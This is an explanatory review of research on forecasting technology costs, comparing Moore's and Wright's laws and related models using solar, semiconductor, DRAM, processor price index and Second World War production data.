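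Nagy and colleagues also used the error model to put a range on a forecast of the future cost of electricity from home solar panels. From data for 1977 to 2009, they forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The ranges show the expected size of an error and are not confidence limits, so the actual cost could easily fall outside them. Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law, although Wright's law had ranked first, because Wright's law would also have required a forecast of solar production.

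### How the five laws ranked

Wright's law produced the best forecasts overall. Goddard's law did worse at short horizons, with a significantly higher intercept than every other law. The Sinclair equation did worse at long horizons, with a significantly steeper slope than Goddard's law and both versions of Wright's. Moore's law was slightly worse than Wright's at long horizons, and its steeper slope was borderline significant at the 5% level.

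That boundary result is weak evidence. Comparing both the intercept and the slope for each of the ten pairs of laws makes twenty tests. Even if all five laws were equally good, on average one of the twenty tests would be significant at the 5% level. The difference between Moore's and Wright's laws also shows up mainly at long horizons, where the forecasts come from few products.

Nagy and colleagues inferred from the poor short-term forecasts of Goddard's law that cumulative production contains information that yearly production lacks, which suggests that learning matters in addition to scale. They also thought Goddard's law did well enough to suggest that economies of scale are important. Both results have a simpler explanation. Yearly production fluctuates much more than cumulative production. For primary magnesium, the standard deviation of annual growth was three times as large for yearly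 production as for cumulative production. A forecast from Goddard's law follows every rise and fall in output, whether or not cost does, and this hurts most at short horizons, when cost has had little time to fall. Over decades, yearly and cumulative production grow at about the same rate, so Goddard's law would forecast nearly as well as Wright's for the same reason that Moore's does, regardless of what makes the cost fall.

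Nagy and colleagues suspected that Moore's law would fall further behind Wright's law over longer periods. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues had examined six long records of progress in computing and related technologies and found that improvement had sped up over time. Moore's law can't represent this because it assumes a constant yearly percentage improvement, but Wright's law can if production growth speeds up too.

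### Why the combined model dropped out

The combined model fitted past costs well but made large and inconsistent forecasting errors, so Nagy and colleagues removed it before ranking the others. Their main text doesn't give the size of these errors. They called the pattern a sign of overfitting, which happens when a model is flexible enough to match the random noise in its data as well as the underlying trend. Matching the noise improves the fit to past data but doesn't help predict future costs.

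Collinearity makes the problem worse for this model. Suppose log cost has fallen by about 0.10 a year while log cumulative production has grown by 0.30 a year. A little noise can lead the regression to estimate a = 0.55 and b = −1.5, or a = −0.35 and b = 1.5. Both pairs reproduce the average decline, because 0.55 − 1.5 × 0.30 and −0.35 + 1.5 × 0.30 both equal 0.10. If growth in log cumulative production then slows to 0.20 a year, the first pair gives a cost after ten years of 8% of today's, and the second gives 165%. Moore's law gives 37% and Wright's law 51%.

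Coefficients this extreme are quite possible with the available records. The data set that Lafond and colleagues used has 13 years of data for ethylene. Ethylene's cumulative production grew by 0.114 a year with a standard deviation of only 0.005, and its yearly cost shocks were about 0.057. The standard error of b in the combined model is therefore 0.057/(0.005 × √12), or about 3.3. Wright's law fitted alone has an exponent of 0.53, so the combined model's estimate of b could plausibly range from about −6 to 7.

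The combined model could therefore correctly describe how costs fall and still forecast badly. Moore's and Wright's laws each have a single slope to estimate, and one slightly wrong slope can forecast better than two slopes with large errors in opposite directions. The Sinclair equation also has two slopes, and Nagy and colleagues blamed its poor long-range forecasts on the extra parameter. Their result is evidence against estimating a and b from one short record. They did not test coefficients estimated from many products together, or from a period when production changed suddenly, and these might forecast better.

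### The retest on 51 technologies

Lafond and colleagues compared Moore's and Wright's laws again with a different method. They modeled both as random walks, so each forecast started from the latest price instead of a fitted line. They fitted both laws to only the last five yearly changes, whereas Nagy and colleagues had used all the earlier data. Most of the 51 technologies came from Farmer and Lafond's test of Moore's law alone. They left out DNA sequencing because no production data were available for it.

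To compare the laws fairly, they divided the errors of both by the same number, the volatility estimated from past changes in cost. The errors were highly correlated, and in the great majority of cases both laws missed in the same direction by a similar amount. Wright's law was only slightly better, and its advantage was clearest at the longest horizons, for which there were few forecasts.

The two laws also leave about the same amount of variation in cost unexplained when fitted to the full records. In Lafond and colleagues' estimates, the yearly shocks are smaller under Moore's law for at least 20 products and smaller under Wright's law for at least 12, and most of the differences are tiny. The largest differences favor Moore's law for some products and Wright's law for others. For hard disk drives, the shocks are 0.314 under Moore's law and 0.364 under Wright's. For titanium sponge, they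 are 0.099 under Moore's law and 0.075 under Wright's.

So the near-tie does not depend on whether the forecasts come from fitted lines or random walks, or on how much history is fitted. But the two studies used nearly the same data, so their agreement is weak evidence about products outside it.

### Alberth's different result

By contrast, Alberth (2008) concluded in *Forecasting technology costs via the experience curve* that experience curves were "vastly superior" to time as a predictor of cost. An earlier version, *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2007), explains how the experience-curve forecasts worked.

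The earlier version covers 12 technologies: solar modules, DRAM, laser diodes, the Ford Model T, two types of gas turbine plant, nuclear plants, Brazilian ethanol and four chemical products. Alberth fitted Wright's law to the first two data points of each record, forecast the cost after one to six further doublings of cumulative production, then added the next data point and repeated the process. This gave up to 130 forecasts one doubling ahead.

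When Alberth measured the errors in logarithms, these forecasts were not, on average, too high or too low by a statistically significant amount. At six doublings, which only four technologies reached, the average error was about 5%, while a product with a learning rate of 20% would have become 74% cheaper. But errors in opposite directions cancel in this average, so it can be small even when individual forecasts are poor. For combined-cycle gas turbine plants, forecasts two doublings ahead ranged from 18% too low to 10% too high, though the cost fell by only about 22% over the whole 16-year record.

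Seven of the 12 technologies are also among the 51 that Lafond and colleagues tested, so the choice of products probably explains only part of the disagreement. A more likely reason is that Alberth scored forecasts by the number of doublings ahead, while Lafond and colleagues, like Nagy and colleagues, scored them by the number of years ahead. A doubling typically took two to six years.

Suppose that cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and that a doubling takes two years at first but later takes six. A time trend fitted to the early years has cost falling by 20% every two years. Over a six-year doubling, it forecasts three such falls, to 51% of the starting cost, when the actual cost is 80%, so it is off by a factor of about 1.6. Two years into that doubling, it is off by a factor of only 1.2. Scoring by doublings therefore lengthens the forecast period when growth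 has slowed, which is when a time trend does worst. Starting from two data points could add to this, because early growth is often the fastest and a trend fitted to so few years includes little data from slower periods.

Scoring by doublings suits someone who wants to know what a technology will cost once a certain amount of it has been made, but not someone who needs its cost in 2040, because the forecast has no date.

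Alberth also tested giving recent data more weight, with the weight rising by 10% or 20% for each later year. This made the forecasts less biased on average but more spread out. The lower bias gives limited support for the idea that learning rates drift over time, but the wider spread suggests that older data are still useful.

A modest error in a cost forecast can produce a very large error in a budget. Alberth calculated how much extra Brazil would have to pay for ethanol before it became as cheap as petrol. Forecasts of this total were wrong by more than a factor of ten until buyers had already paid about 70% of it. The total depends on where ethanol's cost curve crosses the price of petrol, and because the curve falls gently, a small change in its slope moves that point a long way.

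### Future production as an input

Both large tests used actual future production in Wright's law, which a real forecaster would not know. To forecast the cost in 1990 from data up to 1980, for example, Nagy and colleagues used the actual cumulative production of 1990. Lafond and colleagues, who did the same, note that this is common practice. Moore's law used only the date. The tests therefore measured how well Wright's law turns a correct production forecast into a cost forecast. That is the right test for a government that controls production, but anyone else would have to forecast production too, which would add errors. The small lead of Wright's law in these tests therefore overstates its value to them.

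The actual production figures may also contain information about cost. If a technical breakthrough cuts a product's cost in 1985, buyers will probably buy more of it by 1990. A Wright's law hindcast that uses actual 1990 production then includes some information about the breakthrough, even if production has no effect on cost. This would improve the hindcasts of Wright's law but not those of Moore's law. Neither study measured how much of the lead comes from this.

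Moore's law forecasts nearly as well as Wright's despite this disadvantage, which is a good reason to use it for ordinary forecasts by date. Its accuracy does not show that production has no effect on cost.

### The limits of the data

Most of the data in both tests come from the Performance Curve Database, which Lafond and colleagues warn is not a representative sample of products because it draws on published experience curves. Goods that failed after a few years would also rarely have the ten years of unbroken cost and production data needed to be among the 62 technologies. Alberth acknowledged the same problem in a study where every technology had been at least somewhat successful.

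The mix of products is also narrow, since 40 of the 51 series are chemicals, plastics, fibres or metals. Many of these come from a 1972 collection by the Boston Consulting Group. Low-density polyethylene and aluminium each appear twice, in series of different lengths. Half of the series have 15 years of data or less. The milk and car series track a measure of performance other than cost, and the experience variable for cars is the distance people drove.

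These choices probably make both laws look more accurate than they are, because they favour products whose trends continued, but it is less clear that they favour one law over the other. Their main effect is to remove cases of uneven growth, which could show which law forecasts better. Average yearly production grew in all 51 series. In 45 of them, the standard deviation of the yearly growth of log cumulative production was less than half its average. The other six are titanium sponge, black-and-white televisions, laser diodes, polystyrene, primary magnesium and wind turbines, so only about six of the 51 products can help much in comparing the laws.

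Nagy and colleagues wrote that telling Moore's law from Wright's law would take enough examples in which production does not grow exponentially, which their database lacked. They also noted that yearly production rarely fell much in their data, which limits the test of Goddard's law. A large fall in output would separate Goddard's law from Wright's law, because only Goddard's law would forecast a rising cost.

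Other evidence on uneven growth favours Moore's law, which forecasts cost from time. Lafond and colleagues report that Magee and co-authors (2016) found costs still falling exponentially in fields where experience had not grown exponentially. However, Magee and co-authors measured experience by the number of patents each year, which is only a rough proxy for production.

### Later tests

Meng and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts from expert surveys with forecasts from models based on Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, every method tended to forecast slower falls in cost than actually happened. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite bias at long horizons, where costs tended to fall slightly less than forecast. Six technologies from one sector are too few to show which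 bias is more typical, and researchers tend to pick energy technologies that people already care about because their costs are falling.

In *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, Baumgärtner (2025) argues that statistical models forecast more accurately than the alternatives when enough data exist, citing both the 2021 comparison and the 62-technology test. The 2021 comparison is more relevant to this claim, because the 62-technology test, by Nagy and colleagues, compared only statistical equations with one another.

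Baumgärtner also found overfitting and selection bias in recent models of how far solar and wind power can grow. Many of the published limits did not hold up to closer statistical testing. Like most technologies in the database, solar and wind have not yet departed significantly from exponential growth worldwide. As long as their production keeps growing this steadily, more years of data will add little to the comparison between Moore's law and Wright's.

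## How well have the laws forecast semiconductor costs?

Moore's law has described chip costs well over several decades, but much less well over periods of five or six years. DRAM prices fell by about 32% a year on average between 1974 and 2016, but the pace ranged from a fall of 46% a year to a slight rise. Forecasts for processors are harder to judge because price indexes for the same chips differ widely. For 2009 to 2013, one index shows prices falling by 6% a year and another by 42%.

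### Moore's projections for 1970 and 1975

In 1965 Moore projected that the cost of a component would fall by about 37% a year, to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970. In a 1975 paper he reported that cost per function had dropped several thousand-fold, which allows a rough check. If that means a factor of 3,000 to 6,000 over the sixteen years from 1959, cost fell by 39–42% a year.

Part of the fall came before the projection. In the six years to 1965, cost per component fell almost as fast as complexity rose, so by at most about 64-fold. This leaves a fall of roughly 50- to 90-fold between 1965 and 1975, or 32–36% a year, so Moore's rate was about right, and perhaps slightly too fast. "Several thousand" is too vague to judge the rate more precisely, and it gives no separate figure for 1970.

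The component counts are for the chip with the lowest cost per component in the 1965 paper and for the most complex chip in the 1975 paper. Moore (1995), in *1995 SPIE Speech*, recalled assuming that the two counts would be close, because cost per component rises steeply once a chip has more components than the number that minimizes it. If he was right, the change of measure makes little difference to the score.

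Moore's 1965 forecast of growth in components per chip was more accurate than his explanation of how the industry would achieve it. He calculated that manufacturers could already place components two thousandths of an inch apart, so 65,000 of them would need only about a quarter of a square inch. He did not rely on finer lines, but in 1975 he attributed much of the growth to them.

### Why cost per transistor fell at a steady rate

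Chip makers print circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and cut it into chips. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, writes the manufacturing cost of a transistor as a product:

cost per transistor = (processing cost per unit area of working silicon) × (silicon area per transistor)

The semiconductor industry advances in generations called technology nodes, each named after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). Each new generation typically made the smallest feature on a chip 30% narrower, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Processing a given area cost more with each generation, but manufacturers occasionally moved to larger wafers, which brought the cost back down, so it rose only slowly over the long run.

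If processing cost per area stays constant, cost per transistor halves with each generation, and m in the general form of Moore's law is ln 2 divided by the number of years between generations. Until the mid-1990s a generation lasted about three years, so m was 0.23 and cost fell 21% a year. After that a generation lasted about two years, so cost fell 29% a year. Flamm treats a fall of 20–30% a year as a minimum for the most competitive chips, because better circuit designs lowered costs further.

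The two-year pace was partly planned. In the early 1990s SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers, sponsored a roadmap to speed up new chip generations, and it grew into an international one. Equipment makers, materials suppliers and chip makers used it to have their parts of each generation ready at the same time. A forecast is more likely to come true when an industry adopts it as a timetable, but only while the industry can keep to it.

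Both conditions for a constant rate later weakened. The industry expected 450-millimetre wafers to arrive with the 22-nanometre generation in 2012, but they did not. Intel kept to its two-year cycle until 2014 and then fell behind. In 2018 Flamm reported that Intel expected its next generation, at 10 nanometres, no earlier than late 2018. The final version of the study, *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2021), gave the date as late 2019, about five years after the previous generation. If cost per transistor still halved with each generation, a five-year gap would mean a fall of only 13% a year.

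### DRAM prices by period

Flamm compiled price indexes for memory chips. The table's figures up to 1999 come from an index based on a consulting firm's data on average world sales prices. The later figures come from the Bank of Korea's index of DRAM export prices in dollars. Most DRAM production had moved to Korea by then.

| Period | Yearly change in DRAM prices |
|---|---|
| 1974–1980 | −46% |
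| 1980–1985 | −43% |
| 1985–1990 | −25% |
| 1990–1995 | −17% |
| 1995–1999 | −46% |
| 1999–2005 | −29% |
| 2005–2011 | −38% |
| 2011–2016 | +2% |

Joined, the two indexes show prices falling by an average of about 32% a year, or roughly 18-million-fold over 43 years. Flamm links the slow decade after 1985 to trade disputes between the United States and Europe on one side and Asian memory producers on the other. Prices also move with profit margins. In the late 1990s a glut made memory prices fall faster than costs, squeezing makers' margins, which later recovered.

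Changes of pace this large can occur without a change in the underlying trend. Expressed as continuous rates, the eight figures in the table have a standard deviation of about 0.23. If DRAM's true drift had been constant, with the yearly volatility of 0.383 that Lafond and colleagues calculated, averages over five or six years would have a standard deviation of about 0.17 with independent shocks. With shocks autocorrelated at θ = 0.63, it would be about 0.23. So a single constant rate with persistent shocks could have produced the whole pattern, including what look like separate eras.

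Moore's law performed worst in the last period. A forecaster at the end of 2011 who used the DRAM drift and volatility from the earlier worked example would have expected the price to fall to 11% of its starting level in five years. The top of the 95% range would have been 64.5% with independent shocks and 113% with θ = 0.63. The Bank of Korea's export index rose to about 112% of its starting level, and its producer price index for DRAM, converted to dollars, ended at about 93%. Both are far outside the narrower range and just inside the wider one. Removing general inflation from the indexes would lower each figure by several points.

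The export index may understate the fall in the cost of a bit. Flamm believes the Bank of Korea updates the weights in its indexes only every five years, so they may be slow to include newer, denser chips. The Bank of Japan's memory index, whose weights are updated every year, fell by 14% a year over the same period, to about 48% of its starting level, which is within even the narrower range. But that index also includes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off and was falling in price faster than DRAM.

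Flamm attributes the slowdown largely to the difficulty of making memory cells smaller, which Micron, the main American producer, regularly mentioned to investors. In flash memory, Micron planned no generations below 16 nanometres and instead stacked cells vertically, which was cheaper with its existing manufacturing processes. Cost per bit can therefore keep falling after cells stop shrinking, so a forecast of it does not need to assume that one method of reducing cost will last.

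Memory prices can also jump during shortages. When manufacturers run at full capacity, they charge large buyers more, and those buyers may turn to distributors for extra chips, which raises prices there too. A DRAM price more than 37% above its starting level after one year would be outside the model's 95% range. After two years, the limit is 22% above the starting level with independent shocks and about 52% above it with θ = 0.63. A shortage that doubled prices within a year would therefore put them well outside the range, even though DRAM's volatility makes the range wide.

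### Which price index for processors?

A processor's price per transistor is a poor measure of what a buyer gets for the money, because processors also differ in speed, memory and design. Economists therefore use two main kinds of price index that adjust for quality.

A matched-model index follows the price of each model over time and averages the changes. Suppose a processor sells for $200 and the maker never changes the price. A year later the maker adds a model that is 30% faster, also at $200. The price of a given amount of performance has fallen by 23%, but the index does not move because no model's price has changed. The method works if the maker cuts the prices of old models when better ones arrive.

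A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how price depends on quality, then measures how much the price of a given quality falls each year. The result depends on how the researcher measures quality.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, compared both kinds of index for Intel's desktop processors. Intel cut the posted price of every model introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year, but did so for only about 60% of models introduced from 2004 to 2009 and about 20% of later ones. A matched-model index would therefore have missed more and more of the improvement. The decline in the official US producer price index, which Byrne and colleagues could closely reproduce with matched models, slowed sharply.

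| Index | Yearly fall, 2000–2004 | Yearly fall, 2004–2009 | Yearly fall, 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official producer price index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| Hedonic, quality measured by benchmark scores, early prices only | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Hedonic, quality measured by benchmark scores, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Hedonic, quality measured by chip characteristics, early prices only | 41% | 18% | 14% |

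Byrne and colleagues prefer the index in the second row. It uses prices from early in each model's life, when they think posted prices were closest to what customers paid, and measures quality by scores on standard software tests. From 2009 to 2013, the price of a processor of constant quality would have fallen to 11% of its starting level on this index, but only to 78% on the official one. This sevenfold gap is larger than the factor of six on either side of a five-year DRAM forecast, so the choice of index can matter more than error in the forecast.

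The preferred index falls steeply partly because of how it values speed. In most of the later regressions, a processor with a 10% higher score cost about 28% more, so the index counts a 10% gain in performance as a 28% gain in value. A simpler measure, price per unit of performance, fell more slowly. The average posted price of new models fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, and their performance rose by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, which implies a fall of about 31% a year. The preferred index also fell unevenly. Nearly half of its decline between 2009 and 2013, measured in logarithms, came between 2010 and 2011.

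Flamm disagrees with Byrne and colleagues. He built a hedonic index from chip characteristics such as clock speed, power use and the number of cores (separate processing units on a chip). Prices on this index fell by 37% a year from 2006 to 2009, 14% in the following two years and only 3% from late 2010 to mid-2014. He also tested whether Intel's posted prices for older chips had stopped reflecting actual prices. If Intel had begun giving hidden discounts on older chips after 2006, retail prices should have begun falling faster relative to posted prices as chips aged. In 1,580 monthly observations of 163 models between 2000 and 2010, retail prices fell by about 0.6% for each month of age, and this rate did not change significantly after 2006.

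The retail test is useful evidence, but most processors went to large computer makers under private contracts, and neither side has those prices. The test also ends in 2010, before the period when the indexes differ most.

The two sides also disagree about how to measure quality. Byrne and colleagues argue that lists of characteristics give too much weight to clock speed, which stopped rising around 2004 because faster chips overheated. Intel then improved performance in other ways, and a regression that omits these improvements would show chips hardly improving. In the 2021 version, Flamm replies that a few characteristics explain 99% of the differences in test scores. He adds that characteristics belong in the regression even if the scores measure performance perfectly, because they also affect what a chip costs to make. He thinks the steady decline is most likely an artefact of the variables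 Byrne and colleagues left out. Byrne and colleagues did try including both scores and characteristics, but the estimates were erratic.

Performance improved more slowly over time in both sides' data. Byrne and colleagues report that test scores grew 60% a year in the 1990s, 41% a year from 2000 to 2004 and 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. The fall in processor prices therefore seems likely to have slowed, though probably by less than in the official index. Higher profit margins may account for part of the slowdown. Flamm notes that from about 2010 Intel set out to raise its margins, while its rival AMD had become a weaker competitor.

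### Did cost per transistor stop falling after 28 nanometres?

Around 2012, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which design chips but pay others to make them, began to complain publicly that transistors were no longer getting cheaper. Some foundries, the contract manufacturers that make such chips, agreed. According to Flamm, Samsung's director of foundry marketing said that cost per transistor had risen in the 14-nanometre generation and would keep rising. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometre generation for their graphics chips and waited five years to move on from 28 nanometres. Their decision to wait is stronger evidence than the complaints, because customers have a reason to complain about prices whatever happens to costs.

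At its 2015 investor meeting, Intel argued that its cost per transistor was falling faster than before, by 19% a year between its 22- and 14-nanometre generations. But it had shown investors a different cost history in 2012. Flamm read the values off both charts and put them on the same scale, with the 90-nanometre generation as 100.

| Generation and Intel's first use of it | Cost index shown in 2012 | Cost index shown in 2015 |
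|---|---|---|
| 90 nm, 2004 | 100 | 100 |
| 45 nm, 2007 | 28 | 50 |
| 22 nm, 2012 | 11 | 26 |
| 14 nm, 2014 | not shown | 16 |

The 2012 chart implies that costs fell 23% a year from 2004 to 2012, while the 2015 chart implies 15%. The decline slows after 2007 in the 2012 chart, but in the 2015 chart it is slower throughout and then speeds up. Flamm thinks Intel probably changed its definition, from the number of transistors on real chips to a theoretical density that ignores the extra space needed for wiring.

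Intel also projected in its 2015 chart that cost per transistor would be 41% lower at 10 nanometres than at 14. Flamm's table lists this as a fall of 21% a year, which would be correct for a gap of two and a quarter years, but the dates in the table are three and a quarter years apart. The correct rate is about 15% a year, or about 10% with the later launch date of late 2019.

Both sides could be right, because they were counting different costs. Flamm suspects that the charts showing rising costs include the fixed costs of a new design, while a manufacturer's processing cost excludes them. According to a study he cites, designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million in 2004, $170 million at 32/28 nanometres and $270 million at 16/14. The photomasks, the stencils used to print the circuit, cost $450,000 to $700,000 a set at 130 nanometres and $10 million to $18 million at 14.

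By a rough calculation, a company must need the equivalent of about 32,000 wafers at 32 nanometres before moving to 14 nanometres is cheaper. A wafer costs about $5,300 at 32 nanometres and $8,100 at 14, if Flamm's estimates for 130 nanometres are scaled up by Intel's 2015 figures. On the same figures, a 14-nanometre wafer holds about 3.75 times as many transistors, so the move saves about $3,100 for each 32-nanometre wafer replaced. But the design costs $100 million more, and the more expensive masks raise the break-even volume further.

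Intel sold perhaps 300 to 400 million processors in 2014, so it could spread these costs across them. A company with a specialised chip had no such volume, so the older generation had become cheaper for it. Manufacturers responded by expanding old factories, and the industry expected at the time that capacity on 200-millimetre wafers, an older size, would grow by almost 20% by 2020.

Moore's law gives one cost for each date, but after 28 nanometres no single figure described everyone's costs. The number of copies of a design a company would sell mattered more. This effect is closer to the economies of scale in Goddard's law than to learning, although the relevant volume is the total run of one design, not a year's output. All of this evidence is from 2017 or earlier, so it doesn't cover later generations.

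### Computing over more than a century

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compared manual calculation with the machines that followed, most recently those built on chips, and found that computers had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the standard. Spread over a century, the difference between those figures changes the yearly rate of improvement by only about four percentage points.

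The pace of improvement was far from constant. In an earlier draft of *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2002) estimated that computing improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, and that progress accelerated sharply around the war. Performance for a given amount of money rose by a factor of 1 trillion to 5 trillion between 1900 and the time of the draft.

A constant-rate forecast made in 1940 would have been wrong by a factor of about 25 billion by 2000. A tenfold gain over a century is 2.3% a year, which would have given about a fourfold gain by 2000, but the actual gain was at least 100 billion-fold. On these figures, the cost of computing fell by at least 34% a year after the war. A single rate fitted to the whole century would be about 24% a year, which is too slow for every decade after the war and too fast for every decade before it.

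After a single break in the rate of cost decline, a forecaster can discard the older data and use a constant rate from then on. If the decline speeds up gradually, which is one way to read the six long records that Nagy, Farmer and colleagues examined, a constant rate fitted to past data is always too low. Suppose that m rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.4 over a 40-year record and keeps rising at the same pace. The average over the record is 0.3, so Moore's law forecasts that cost will fall to 5% of its present level in ten years, but it will fall to 1.4%.

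Using a shorter record reduces this bias but makes the estimate of m less precise. Another option is to assume that the acceleration will continue. In 2000, this would have given a worse forecast than Moore's law with a constant rate, because the growth of processor performance slowed over the next decade.

### Time or production?

Chip makers usually lower the cost of a new chip quickly in its first years, mostly by raising the yield. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) measured how much of this reduction comes from production, using quarterly data from individual companies on seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992. Learning rates averaged 20%, so w was about 0.32.

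A company learned three times as much from one more unit of its own production as from one more unit of a rival's. It can still learn more from its rivals in total, because together they may produce far more than it does. If a company makes a fifth of the industry's output, its rivals make 80 units for every 20 of its own, and it learns as much from those 80 as from about 27 of its own. Learning spilled over between countries as much as within them, which weakens the case for subsidising a national chip industry to keep its knowledge at home.

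Irwin and Klenow found that little learning carried over from one DRAM generation to the next. Each new generation therefore starts near the top of its own learning curve, and total past DRAM production is a poor measure of useful experience. This may not hold for all chips. Gruber's *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (1998) found "pervasive" learning between generations of EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power.

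*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate efforts to raise yields and cut costs, not to an incidental effect of volume. Production itself may therefore not cause the learning. Some of the knowledge is also specific to the place where engineers developed the process, so a company loses part of it when it moves the process elsewhere.

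The 20% learning rate is much lower than the 38% from fitting Wright's law to the whole history of DRAM. One would expect this difference if part of the decline came from new generations arriving on a schedule.

This suggests a way around the collinearity that makes the combined model hard to fit to DRAM. A forecaster could take b from the study of companies instead of estimating it from the industry's history. With b = 0.32 and cumulative production growing at 0.634 a year, learning accounts for 0.20 of the yearly fall of 0.446 in log cost, which leaves 0.24 for the time coefficient a. This is only an illustration, because the 20% learning rate applies to experience with one generation and the growth rate applies to all DRAM ever made.

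The split matters if production slows. If the growth of cumulative production halved, Moore's law would still forecast a fall of 36% a year, and Wright's law would forecast about 20%. The combined model with these coefficients would forecast about 29%.

None of the three laws would have forecast the flat DRAM prices of 2011 to 2016. With positive coefficients, they all forecast falling costs as long as production continues. Slower growth in production could, however, have brought Wright's forecast closer to the actual price.

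## What happens to cost when production does not grow steadily?

When production slows or drops, unit cost tends to keep falling, but more slowly. The best evidence comes from American military production in the Second World War, when output rose sharply and then fell for reasons that had little to do with price. About half of the fall in cost was associated with time and about half with cumulative production, though the split is uncertain. At one bomber plant, however, labour per aircraft eventually rose after the plant cut its output.

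Such cases matter because Moore's law, Wright's law and the combined model give different forecasts only when the growth of production changes.

### Why the war set demand

Lafond and colleagues chose to study the Second World War in their 2020 working paper because lower prices did little to raise wartime orders. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the government ordered according to military need. In 1940 it had twelve official criteria for placing contracts, including price. By March 1942 it had three: speed of delivery, saving the best facilities for the most difficult products, and choosing firms that needed the least extra machinery.

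Price still had a small influence on orders. Where two types of plane could do the same job, the government may have bought more of the cheaper one, and an efficient supplier could hope for repeat orders. Either effect would make production seem to lower cost more than it did. But the military needed planes, ships, tanks and ammunition at the same time, and most factories were running near full capacity, so the government had little room to shift its orders towards the cheapest products.

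Wartime output also departed from the usual steady growth, rising quickly until 1943, levelling off, and falling in 1945. In the wartime data, the correlation between time and the logarithm of cumulative production is between 0.59 and 0.86, compared with more than 0.90 throughout Lieberman's chemical data. Some collinearity remains, and a correlation of 0.86 still makes the standard errors about twice as large as they would be with no correlation.

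### An armoured car whose output peaked early

Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 cars a month that September, dropped sharply by the following spring, and later recovered only in part. By June 1945 Ford had made 3,773 cars, an average of about 145 a month. The labour needed per car fell more or less continuously, including after output peaked.

This fits Wright's law but not Goddard's law, under which a drop in output raises cost. The labour hours also form a nearly straight line when plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic scales, so they fell steeply at first and then flattened out. Wright's law implies this shape even at constant output, because a factory that makes the same number every month doubles its cumulative production in the second month but adds only 4% to it in the twenty-sixth. Moore's law implies the same percentage fall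 every month.

### Three sets of records

The M-20 is one product, so Lafond and colleagues assembled three much larger data sets. The first has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit. Of these, 124 are for aircraft, each usually covering one model at one plant. Another five are for types of ship, and 23 are for Ford products, mostly vehicles.

The second covers 523 products, from fighter planes and ammunition to clothing and radar, and gives an "early" and a "late" unit cost for each. For many products, these costs are from August 1942 and August 1945. Diana Greenwald found the costs in a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives, and the team matched them to official monthly production figures.

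The third consists of ten indexes of contract prices from January 1942 to August 1945. They cover the War Department as a whole, its Air Forces, its Service Forces, and the seven branches of the Service Forces, such as Ordnance and Signal.

Only the second and third sets measure cost or price, and labour hours can fall much faster than either. In Mishina's figures for Boeing's B-17 bomber, the labour hours in each airframe fell by 89% between 1941 and 1944, but the price the government paid fell by only 40% between the first B-17E ($242,200) and the final B-17G ($144,824), partly because materials made up most of the cost.

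### How the decline divides between time and production

Lafond and colleagues fitted the combined model in monthly changes, with current output as a third variable in some versions:

change in ln C = −a − b·(change in ln Z) + c·(change in ln Q)

Here Q is monthly production, and all the products in a data set share the same coefficients. For the 523 products with only two recorded costs, they used the whole change between the two dates:

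total fall in ln C = a·(months between the dates) + b·(total rise in ln Z)

Two products observed over the same 36 months have the same time term, so any systematic difference between them that is correlated with production affects the estimate of b.

The table shows the results without current output. All rates are monthly.

| | Labour hours | Munitions costs | Contract prices |
|---|---|---|---|
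| Average fall in ln C (m) | 0.066 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Average growth of ln Z (g) | 0.201 | 0.074 | 0.035 |
| Exponent with Wright's law alone (w) | 0.253 | 0.098 | 0.189 |
| Experience coefficient (b) | 0.217 | 0.055 | 0.106 |
| Time coefficient (a) | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Share of the decline that came with time | 33% | 60% | 54% |

The share is a/m, which for labour hours is 0.022/0.066, or a third. The 60% for munitions differs from the ratio of the rounded figures because the products were observed for different lengths of time.

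The experience coefficients correspond to learning rates of about 14% for labour hours, 4% for munitions costs and 7% for contract prices. Fitting Wright's law alone gives a larger exponent in every case, about 80% larger for munitions and contract prices. Nordhaus warned about this bias, and its size can be measured here because b is also estimated separately.

In the main regressions, doubling monthly output changed cost by less than 1% after controlling for time and cumulative production. This is much stronger evidence against Goddard's law than the M-20 alone.

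Lafond and colleagues published the final version in 2022 and still concluded that time and experience mattered in "roughly similar proportions". The estimates for labour hours are fairly precise because wartime production grew unevenly and the data include thousands of monthly changes. The standard error of b is 0.022, compared with about 0.48 for the combined model fitted to DRAM.

### How much the shares can be trusted

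The estimate for contract prices is the least certain. Its time coefficient of 0.004 has a standard error of 0.003, so the 54% share could plausibly be anything from none to all of the decline. The experience coefficient of 0.106 is not quite significant at the 5% level.

In the *Online Appendix for "Can stimulating demand drive costs down?"* (2021), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer let each contract index have its own time trend, and the regression coefficient on experience went from −0.106 to 0.004, with a standard error of 0.083. That error is too large to rule out either no effect or the original estimate, so these seven short price indexes cannot show whether experience had an effect. The seven exclude the two totals and the Quartermaster branch, which bought ordinary goods such as clothing. Quartermaster was the only branch whose prices rose, so leaving it out makes the decline in prices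 look more uniform than it was.

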